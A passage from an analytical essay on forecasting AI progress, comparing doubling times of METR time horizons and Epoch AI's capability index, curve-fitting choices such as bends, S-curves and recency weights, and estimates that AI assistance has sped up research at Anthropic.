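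The four forecasts amount to one test because they all start from the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's interval for that model's time horizon runs from 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon was 100 minutes, the long-run forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 would be 243 minutes, well inside the interval for Opus 4.5. The three-month rate is also reconstructed from a published date, but METR published that date before any of the four models came out, so the cutoff was not chosen with hindsight.

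### A jump at o3 or a faster pace

By August 2025, forecasters had to decide whether the recent rise in time horizons was a lasting change in the growth rate or a one-time jump. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of time horizons at 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days historically. But he noted that the data also fitted a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3 in April, followed by progress at close to the historical rate. He forecast a doubling time of around 170 days for the next two years or so, which in doublings per year is about two fifths of the way from the historical rate to the 2025 rate.

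The scores available then supported his caution, because they looked like a jump followed by slower growth. On METR's original suite, the time horizon rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 94 minutes for o3, a doubling time of 68 days. It then rose to 138 minutes for GPT-5, a doubling time of 204 days.

Later evidence favoured a faster pace. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on the same suite in November 2025, for a doubling time of 137 days since o3. METR's revised scores put o3 at 121 minutes and GPT-5 at 214, which shortens the doubling time between them from 204 days to 137. The revised scores for o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 give 158 days. So o3 may well have been above the trend, but progress after it was still faster than the historical rate.

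If we extrapolate from GPT-5's revised score, Greenblatt's doubling time of 170 days gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7.5 hours. The long-run rate gives 6.5 hours and the 2025 rate gives 9.1. The measured value was about 12 hours, so his compromise was more accurate than the long-run rate but less accurate than the 2025 rate.

Forecasters could also err by expecting an acceleration that had not yet appeared in the scores. Before GPT-5, Greenblatt found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Such progress might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 originally scored 2.3 hours, and its revised score was only 3.6 hours.

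### What the enlarged suite changed

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it published doubling times for three starting dates on both suites.

| Models in the fit | Original suite | Enlarged suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't re-measure any model from before 2023, so the 197-day figure comes from a series that combines old scores for those models with new scores for the rest. The near-perfect agreement in the first row is therefore weak evidence that the choice of suite doesn't matter.

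The new suite shortened the recent doubling times because it lowered the time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320, so the gap between them grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. METR had also changed the software it used to run the tests, but three models tested on the new tasks with both systems had very similar horizons.

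On the original suite alone, starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2019 cuts the doubling time by 44%. Switching to the enlarged suite cuts it by about 20%. The change of suite therefore explains part of the shortest doubling time, but the acceleration was already visible on the old tasks. METR gives no intervals for the fits that start in 2024, which include few models. The enlarged suite has only eleven record-setting models in all.

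The faster rate is now the one usually quoted. Newsroom America's report on METR's November 2026 update says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, although METR's first headline figure was seven months. In the update, METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It had added longer and more open-ended tasks, so the new plot continues the trend on a partly different measure.

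### Forecasts for the end of 2026

At the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. A seven-month doubling time would raise that to 18 hours by the end of 2026, thirteen months after the model's release. A four-month doubling time would raise it to 48 hours, and METR's fitted doubling time of 89 days would raise it to about 109.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made her prediction on 14 January, two weeks before METR published the 89-day figure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she reports a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Her median implies a doubling every 5.7 months, which is closer to the long-run rate. A four-month doubling time implies 48 hours, which was above her 80th percentile.

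Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, 73 days after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Doubling every seven months would have brought the horizon to 6.3 hours, and doubling every four months to 7.6. Taken literally, the 12-hour estimate implies a doubling time of 58 days, but its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, and the upper end would mean nearly four doublings.

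Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally either, and gave more weight to the individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that should take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. With ten months of 2026 left, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. Her new guess for the year-end time horizon was over 100 hours, which implies a doubling time of about three months from Opus 4.5 onwards. That is close to what METR's since-2024 fit had already implied in January.

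The old task suite can't be used to tell which forecast was right. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on that suite. That limit is just below the lowest forecast, so a reading of 18 hours would be hard to distinguish from one of 48.

An indirect estimate favours the faster rates. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converts ECI scores into time horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80% reliability for the best model on 1 September 2026. The horizon at 50% reliability must be longer. A seven-month doubling time would have given a 50% horizon of about 12 hours by that date, and a four-month doubling time about 25 hours. However, the conversion assumes that the relationship between ECI scores and time horizons still holds beyond the range in which METR can check it.

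### The newest score is also the noisiest

A recent-only fit depends most on the scores that METR measures least precisely. A least-squares line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the four later models in the first table gives a doubling time of 109 days. Moving Opus 4.6 to the bottom of its interval changes the doubling time to 150 days, and moving it to the top changes it to 70. Uncertainty about this one model therefore covers most of the range of doubling times that forecasters were debating.

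Adding GPT-4's time horizon of 3.5 minutes, from March 2023, makes the fit much steadier. The doubling time becomes 144 days, and it stays between 124 and 155 days when Opus 4.6's time horizon is varied across its interval. But this fit also includes the slower period before 2024, so its slope is too low if the pace has changed permanently.

A forecaster can reduce the problem by multiplying each model's recency weight by a precision weight. On a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.6's interval is 1.7 times as wide as Opus 4.5's, so precision alone would give Opus 4.6 about a third of Opus 4.5's weight. That may discount Opus 4.6 too heavily, because part of each interval reflects METR's choice of tasks, which shifts the scores of neighbouring models in the same direction.

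### One line or two

Forecasters can also let the scores decide whether the trend has a bend. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the comparison needs a penalty for the extra flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is, up to a constant,

BIC = n log(RSS / n) + k log n

where n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of fitted parameters. Lower is better. A bend adds two parameters, its date and a second slope. With 15 models, the bent line must therefore reduce the sum of squared residuals by about 30% to win.

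The trend with a bend wins the comparison on METR's record-setting models. Repeating the comparison thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models, gives a median bend date of April 2024, with half of the dates between February and May 2024. One in twenty falls at or before the start of 2023.

If that date is right, reasoning models can't be the whole cause of the faster growth. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and several earlier models without reasoning training are already on the faster part of the line. Developers may have begun using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they released models that reason at length, which would fit the earlier date.

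The BIC result is weaker than it looks. BIC counts the date of the bend as one ordinary parameter, but searching every possible date gives a bent line more chances to fit noise than an ordinary parameter would. Models from the same developer also aren't independent evidence. Leaving out a random fifth of the models tests whether the bend depends on a few points, not whether it would appear in new data. The models released after March 2025 are better evidence, because the faster rate predicted their time horizons before they were released.

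### A curve that levels off

Some researchers read the same recent scores as a sign that progress was about to slow. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to 15 record-setting models, the latest of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. The curve was

h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

where h is the horizon in minutes, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling. The fit put that point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

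Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes rather than log minutes, which in effect gives recent models much more weight. A 10% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, adds about a thousand times as much to the sum of squared errors as a 10% error on GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes. For small errors, fitting in minutes is equivalent to fitting in log minutes and weighting each model by the square of its horizon. If horizons double every seven months, a model's weight halves for every 3.5 months of age. The 15 models give an effective sample size of only about four, to fit a curve with three unknowns.

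The scores on either side of the inflection point imply a ceiling of between three and four hours. METR had already estimated 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 on its original suite, but that model wasn't among the 15 models, and its interval included the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the paper, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

METR gives a general reason to distrust such fits. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their fit isn't a rigorous forecast. They wanted to show only that the available data did not rule out a plateau, and they were right about that.

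Their other model treats a time horizon as the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. The first has its inflection point in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026, then falls below it. But the long-run exponential was itself too low. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score, a seven-month doubling time gives a horizon of less than four hours by February 2026.

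The single S-curve was the first to fail, although it fitted the past data best. Its mean squared error on the data used to fit it was 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model and 340 for METR's exponential. The comparison favours the S-curve partly because it measures errors in minutes, and the S-curve was fitted to minimise errors in minutes.

Ge and colleagues' two-part model includes a useful proof that a product of S-curves with staggered inflection points keeps growing quickly until the last of them levels off. An exponential trend in AI could therefore depend on a series of separate advances, each of which runs out. No weighting of past scores can show whether another advance is coming. A short bandwidth would follow the current advance closely and reflect its end only after weaker models had come out.

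### Whether the models or the measure changed

The apparent acceleration could also come from the tasks. METR assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the log of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead fitted a flexible curve shared by all AI models. The curve predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did, on all twelve of their accuracy measures.

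The flat stretch they found between 2 and 30 minutes matters because frontier models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025, and a small gain in ability could have carried a model across it quickly. A fit that starts in 2024 begins inside the flat stretch, with GPT-4o at about six minutes, so it could show the horizon growing faster even if ability was not improving any faster.

This probably explains only a small part of the acceleration. The horizons that changed most were 2 to 15 minutes long, and some of the new estimates for them fell outside METR's intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new success curves are nearly the same. The five models from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 are all above the flat stretch, and their doubling time is still about 109 days.

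Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After they rescaled those abilities, METR's log horizons matched them with an R² of 0.996. The typical gap between the two is therefore about 6% of the standard deviation across models, or a quarter of a doubling if that standard deviation is four doublings. Over two years, a four-month doubling time produces 2.6 more doublings than a seven-month one, so a change of that size would show up in the abilities too.

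The human completion times are another possible source of error. METR averages only the times of successful attempts and treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler added the uncertainty from small numbers of attempts and from tasks that nobody completed, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But doubling times changed by less than 10%, far less than the 44% difference between METR's fits since 2019 and since 2024 on the original suite.

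ErnestScribbler couldn't test one bias that might change the slope. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would be shorter than a typical professional's, and the newest models' horizons would be too low. If the times for tasks of about twelve hours should be 50% longer, while those for one-hour tasks are right, the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6 would fall from 97 days to 83. This bias would therefore make the acceleration look smaller than it is.

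The new long tasks in METR's November 2026 update could make the trend steeper or shallower. Nguyen and Fithian point out that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond the length of the old tasks. If difficulty is flat over some range of longer tasks, horizons will rise sharply as models cross that range, and a forecast with a short bandwidth will extrapolate that rise. If difficulty rises steeply, the same steady progress will look like a slowdown. A forecaster should check how difficulty varies with length on the new tasks before concluding that the pace has changed again.

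The pace on METR's tasks may also differ from the pace on ordinary work. According to Newsroom America, the November update included tasks that require judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Naam compares METR-style estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. His estimate of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

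If the gap between benchmark and workplace horizons were constant, both would have the same doubling time. Naam's more serious claim is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Four months is a short period, and staff may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold the internal horizon down. But if the difference in growth rates lasts, a trend fitted only to METR's recent models could forecast the next benchmark result well and still overestimate how quickly AI takes on longer projects at work.

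## The capability index: a faster trend or a new kind of model?

METR's time horizons come mostly from software tasks, so their faster growth could reflect progress in programming more than general progress. The ECI draws on dozens of benchmarks, so it offers a broader check. It also covers enough models to help distinguish faster progress across all developers from a jump that came with a new kind of model.

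### Eight curves on four measures

In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. It fitted eight curves to each, with capability as a function of years since the first model.

| Curve | Form | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
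| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each kind |
| Line with an optional bend | One or two straight pieces, chosen by BIC | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c log t) | Rises very slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises ever faster |
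| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch AI compared the curves in a rolling-origin test. For the ECI, it first fitted the curves to models up to June 2024, then added one model at a time and refitted them. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their root mean squared error on models from the next six months.

Separating reasoning models from the others worked best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these measures, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But on any single measure, several accelerating curves worked nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate. It counted a curve as nearly as good if the curve beat the best one in at least 5% of repeat comparisons, each of which left out one observation or a tenth of the daily data.

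On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests developers haven't focused on in recent training. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training, which makes a change of pace hard to detect. The three measures on which progress sped up are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where developers can easily train models because answers can be checked automatically.

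Splitting the models into reasoning and non-reasoning groups relies on hindsight, as does a cutoff at September 2024. Epoch AI calls the division imperfect because developers also expanded reinforcement learning and used more computation per answer at about the same time.

### Where the two lines overlap

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimates that ECI scores rise by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. Each trend line uses only the models that set a record among their own kind. GPT-4.5 therefore counts towards the non-reasoning line, although the reasoning model o1 had scored higher two months earlier.

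Epoch AI treats every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so reasoning and non-reasoning models overlap only from September 2024 to February 2025. Four developers released both kinds during that time.

| Developer | Non-reasoning model | Reasoning model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, November 2024: 129.4 | o1, December 2024: 142.7 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
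| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024: 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025: 136.2 | 1.0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 141.8 | 7.5 |

The average difference is 7.1 points, and at the non-reasoning pace the time between releases accounts for only about one point. The DeepSeek pair is the cleanest comparison because DeepSeek built both models on the same base. The overlap therefore supports a jump between kinds of model, since a general improvement would also have raised the non-reasoning models of early 2025, but GPT-4.5 was still 5 points below o1.

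The evidence for a change of pace is weaker, because the non-reasoning rate depends heavily on GPT-4. Its date is so far from the average that it accounts for 58% of Σ(x − x̄)² in the non-reasoning fit. Without GPT-4, the other nine models gain 10.8 points a year, and the reasoning line is 1.3 times as steep as theirs instead of 2.2 times. GPT-4's score is also uncertain, and if it were at the bottom of its 90% interval, the non-reasoning rate would be 8.8 points a year.

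Dropping GPT-4 from the data removes a real slow period, since no model beat it for almost a year. But non-reasoning models were already improving quickly in 2024, before reasoning models appeared. The ECI data seem to show both faster progress, which recency weights can capture, and a jump, which can distort forecasts that use those weights.

### Later records

For a while after June 2026, progress looked slower than the reasoning trend. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about 2 points below the trend line. By 1 September, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's score from early June, and the record was 2.7 points below the line.

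Two large jumps followed. GPT-6 Astra scored 169, a level the line would not reach until early December. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. The line predicted 167.9 for that date, with a 90% interval from 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 reached its score about five months earlier than the line predicted.

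Bogaart and colleagues call this "just one data point". Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index, but the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average. The record rose at a rate of 27 points a year from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, but the rate is 22 points a year if measured from GPT-5.5 Pro, which came seven weeks before Fable 5. A forecaster who relies on the last two or three records could get either figure.

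### Smooth weights on the same scores

Epoch AI's candidates didn't include smooth recency weights, but its published scores allow a small direct test of them. The table repeats the earlier six-month test of the uniform fit and the recent-only fit (models since September 2024) at four cutoffs, and adds a fit with exponential weights on the same models as the uniform fit.

| Data up to | Model to forecast | Actual ECI | Uniform fit | Recent-only fit | Half-life of one year | Half-life of six months |
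|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | o3-pro | 147.5 | 140.8 | 153.7 | 144.4 | 148.1 |
| 30 June 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 151.6 | 155.5 | 154.6 | 156.1 |
| 31 December 2025 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.5 | 160.7 | 161.2 | 161.6 |
| 30 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 166.8 | 167.9 | 168.3 | 168.8 |

The uniform fit missed by 5.1 points on average and the recent-only fit by 3.6. The exponential weights missed by 2.6 points with the longer half-life and 1.9 with the shorter one. Their advantage over the recent-only fit comes mostly from the first row, where the recent-only fit had just two models, o1-mini and o1, and extended the rise between them at 23 points a year. The exponential weights still included the models from before September 2024, whose scores rose more slowly, and this lowered the slope.

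The jump to reasoning models distorted the smooth fits somewhat. In June 2025, the fit with a six-month half-life had a slope of 15.8 points a year, steeper than the 14.2 that Epoch AI later found for reasoning models. Its forecast was a point too high, but the bias had faded within a year.

Four forecasts are too few to rank the rules reliably. The half-lives are round numbers, but a forecaster at the time would not have known that they would work well. As in the earlier test, the scores depend partly on later results. None of the rules could have predicted the arrival of reasoning models. With data up to June 2024, the uniform fit and both weighted fits predict between 129 and 131 for o1, which scored 142.7.

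Every forecast for Fable 5.2 is more than 5 points too low. Shortening the half-life to three months raises the forecast only to 169.3 and cuts the effective sample size to six. The older records contained little sign of such a rise. Anthropic's own models may be more informative.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic calculates the AECI with Epoch AI's method but adds many internal benchmarks, so its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones. To measure acceleration, Anthropic fits one slope to its frontier models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one.

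When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the ratio of the later pace to the earlier one depended heavily on the breakpoint. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With a break at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of about 4.3.

The ratio is so sensitive because it spreads the jump at Mythos Preview over the time since the breakpoint. Anthropic fitted a line with a slope of 13.6 to eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. A line that leaves the old trend at Opus 4.5's release has 4.4 months to gain those 5.8 points, which raises its slope to about 29. A line that leaves it at Opus 4.6's release has only two months, so its slope must be about 48. (Anthropic's own figure is higher still, because the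 result also depends on the scores near the breakpoint.)

Claude Opus 4.7 came out a little later and scored only 1.0 point above the same line, within the usual scatter. As with the reasoning models, two kinds of model released at about the same time scored very differently. If research at Anthropic had sped up for all its models, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. This fits a higher level for the Mythos family better than faster progress across all of Anthropic's models, at least in April. Opus 4.7 didn't affect Anthropic's ratio, because Mythos Preview had already set a higher record.

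A jump can also keep the ratio high for months. Suppose Anthropic's pace stayed at 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview added a one-time 5.8 points halfway through the year to October 2026. A separate line fitted to evenly spaced models from that year would have a slope of 22.3, or 1.6 times the old one. A ratio near 1.6 is therefore poor evidence of a faster pace. The trend among models released after Mythos Preview is better evidence, because a one-time jump doesn't make that trend steeper.

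Anthropic's next estimates stayed in an ambiguous range. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report that accompanied the model, and about 1.7 from a later comparison in a Haiku system card. These figures don't all measure the same thing, since a speed-up in research doesn't have to produce an equal speed-up in AECI scores.

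### METR's assessment

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. In the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), they disclose that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, much of which had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the published index but not all the evidence behind METR's conclusion.

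METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since October 2025, but this estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the AECI results.

| Analysis | AECI growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
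| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The alternative analyses matter as much as the interval, because the interval covers random error within one analysis but not the choice between analyses. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic made almost three years of progress at the earlier rate in one year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same range and the same figure of 1.4.

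METR offers two possible explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case part of the later rise is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Both explanations involve differences between developers, which a single trend line can't represent. Someone forecasting the whole frontier has no good reason to use 1.9 just because Anthropic's models are the newest, unless Anthropic is also likely to set the next records.

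Internal models make a pure jump less plausible. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos followed by the old pace, but the internal models do not fit that pattern. But the internal models' data points are not fully independent of the public ones. In a reanalysis of METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) observes that two internal models share dates with public ones and takes each pair to be different versions of the same pretrained model. The scores within each pair differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

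dprkay then fitted a jump and a change of slope together. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Delaying the change of slope by ten weeks, to allow time for the new model to speed up research, raised this to 1.69. Both are below METR's 1.9, as one would expect if METR's single slope includes some of the jump. Even so, dprkay's Mythos line rises by 27 to 29 points a year, about as fast as METR's recent trend. The two fits disagree about the past more than about the next year.

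Fitting the Opus models alone gives an even steeper slope, 34.8 points a year. At that pace, which is unlikely to last, they would soon overtake the Mythos line. dprkay suggests that Opus models may be catching up because Anthropic can now distil them from Mythos. If so, a forecast using a short bandwidth on Opus scores would extrapolate a temporary recovery as if it were a permanent trend.

### What forecasters built on the speed-up

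METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thinks other factors influenced the speed-up in late 2025. If AI is speeding up the research that improves AI, progress should keep accelerating, and even a correctly weighted line will underestimate future capabilities.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to be helping researchers. She treats capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so their growth rates add up. Let c be the growth rate of compute and a that of algorithmic efficiency. If overall growth doubles while compute growth stays the same, the new rate a′ must satisfy

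a′ + c = 2(a + c), so a′ / a = 2 + c/a

If compute had been growing at between half and the full rate of algorithmic efficiency, algorithms must now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally for research, with output proportional to the square root of each. Without extra compute, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, a factor of 4 to 9. Because easy discoveries run out sooner at a faster pace, she raises her rough estimate to a factor of ten. Anthropic staff informally report a factor of about twelve.

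Squaring makes the result very sensitive to METR's ratio. Under the same assumptions, and before the allowance for harder discoveries, a ratio of 1.4 requires only 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour, while 1.1 requires 1.3 to 1.4 times and 2.9 requires 15 to 23 times. The choice of AECI analysis can therefore change the inferred help from AI more than tenfold.

Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz similarly says that a naive extrapolation could put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. Fitting a straight line with kernel weighting would not produce such forecasts, because the line continues at a constant slope however short the bandwidth. The forecasts depend on a theory of why the slope rose and the assumption that the same cause will keep raising it.

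In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, because models are already better at it than he had thought and are improving faster. He moved only moderately towards expecting an explosion in capabilities afterwards. A roughly twofold speed-up with little extra compute is evidence against the view that experiments tightly limit research, but compute could still become a bottleneck later. Some recent gains may also have come from unusually productive reinforcement learning rather than from AI doing more of the research.

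### One break for each developer

In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the user nostalgebraist questions whether the frontier sped up twice. The comment argues that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. OpenAI set most of the records after its acceleration, so its trend became the frontier trend. Anthropic, which adopted large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later, may now be replacing OpenAI at the frontier. In that case, the second speedup would be a one-time change at another company rather than a further doubling of the frontier's pace.

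Epoch AI's public scores allow a partial check. The table gives least-squares slopes through each company's own records, in ECI points per year.

| Company | Models | Number of records | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o (August 2024) | 4 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 14.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 | 13.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | 5 | 18.5 |
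| Anthropic | The same models and Claude Fable 5.2 | 6 | 24.5 |

The scores support the different timing, but OpenAI's change looks much larger than twofold, at least when its record starts with GPT-4. Four models are too few to estimate OpenAI's earlier pace well. Anthropic's ratio is 1.4 up to June 2026 and 1.9 when the fit includes Fable 5.2 but not the Anthropic models released between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The ratio of 1.9 matches METR's main estimate but depends heavily on that one added model.

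If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic has moved to a steeper trend line, so recent models should get more weight and the line should stay straight. If AI assistance is the main cause, the trend line should keep getting steeper. A year of AECI scores can't show which explanation is right, because both predict faster progress since late 2025.

Pretraining loss may help answer this question because it measures how poorly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, so better reasoning training can't lower it. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss trend in December 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that an unreleased model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2 in overall capability. Reinforcement learning therefore can't fully explain that model's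 capability. 机器之心 also reports that Anthropic trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, so enormous training runs don't seem to explain the gains either.

OpenAI's pretraining loss also began falling faster around March 2026, but this doesn't prove that AI did the research. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests this happened because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years, combined two years of accumulated human research with larger training runs. If so, the fast progress comes from a backlog and should slow once OpenAI has used it up. A forecast with a short bandwidth, which gives most of the weight to recent models, would project the catch-up rate too far into the future.

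### Evidence from ordinary research work

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's data count against METR's conclusion. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, similar tools should have had a visible effect at OpenAI too. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as in July, and lines of code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is a reasonable warning against treating code as research output, though researchers could make faster progress by choosing better experiments without running more of them.

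Naam's objection that benchmarks show faster progress than ordinary work does also applies to the index. For the same models, Naam finds that time horizons estimated from ECI scores at 80% reliability are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR considers the link to broader work uncertain. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

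The next public records should narrow the possibilities. If Fable 5.2 was an outlier and the frontier returns to Epoch AI's reasoning line, a record in early May 2027 should score about 175. If Fable 5.2 marked a jump and the old pace continues from its level, that record should score about 181. If the pace of Anthropic's recent records continues, it should score about 186. Records often differ from the trend by two or three points, so one new model could be strong evidence against the lowest forecast, but several would be needed to tell a jump from a faster pace.
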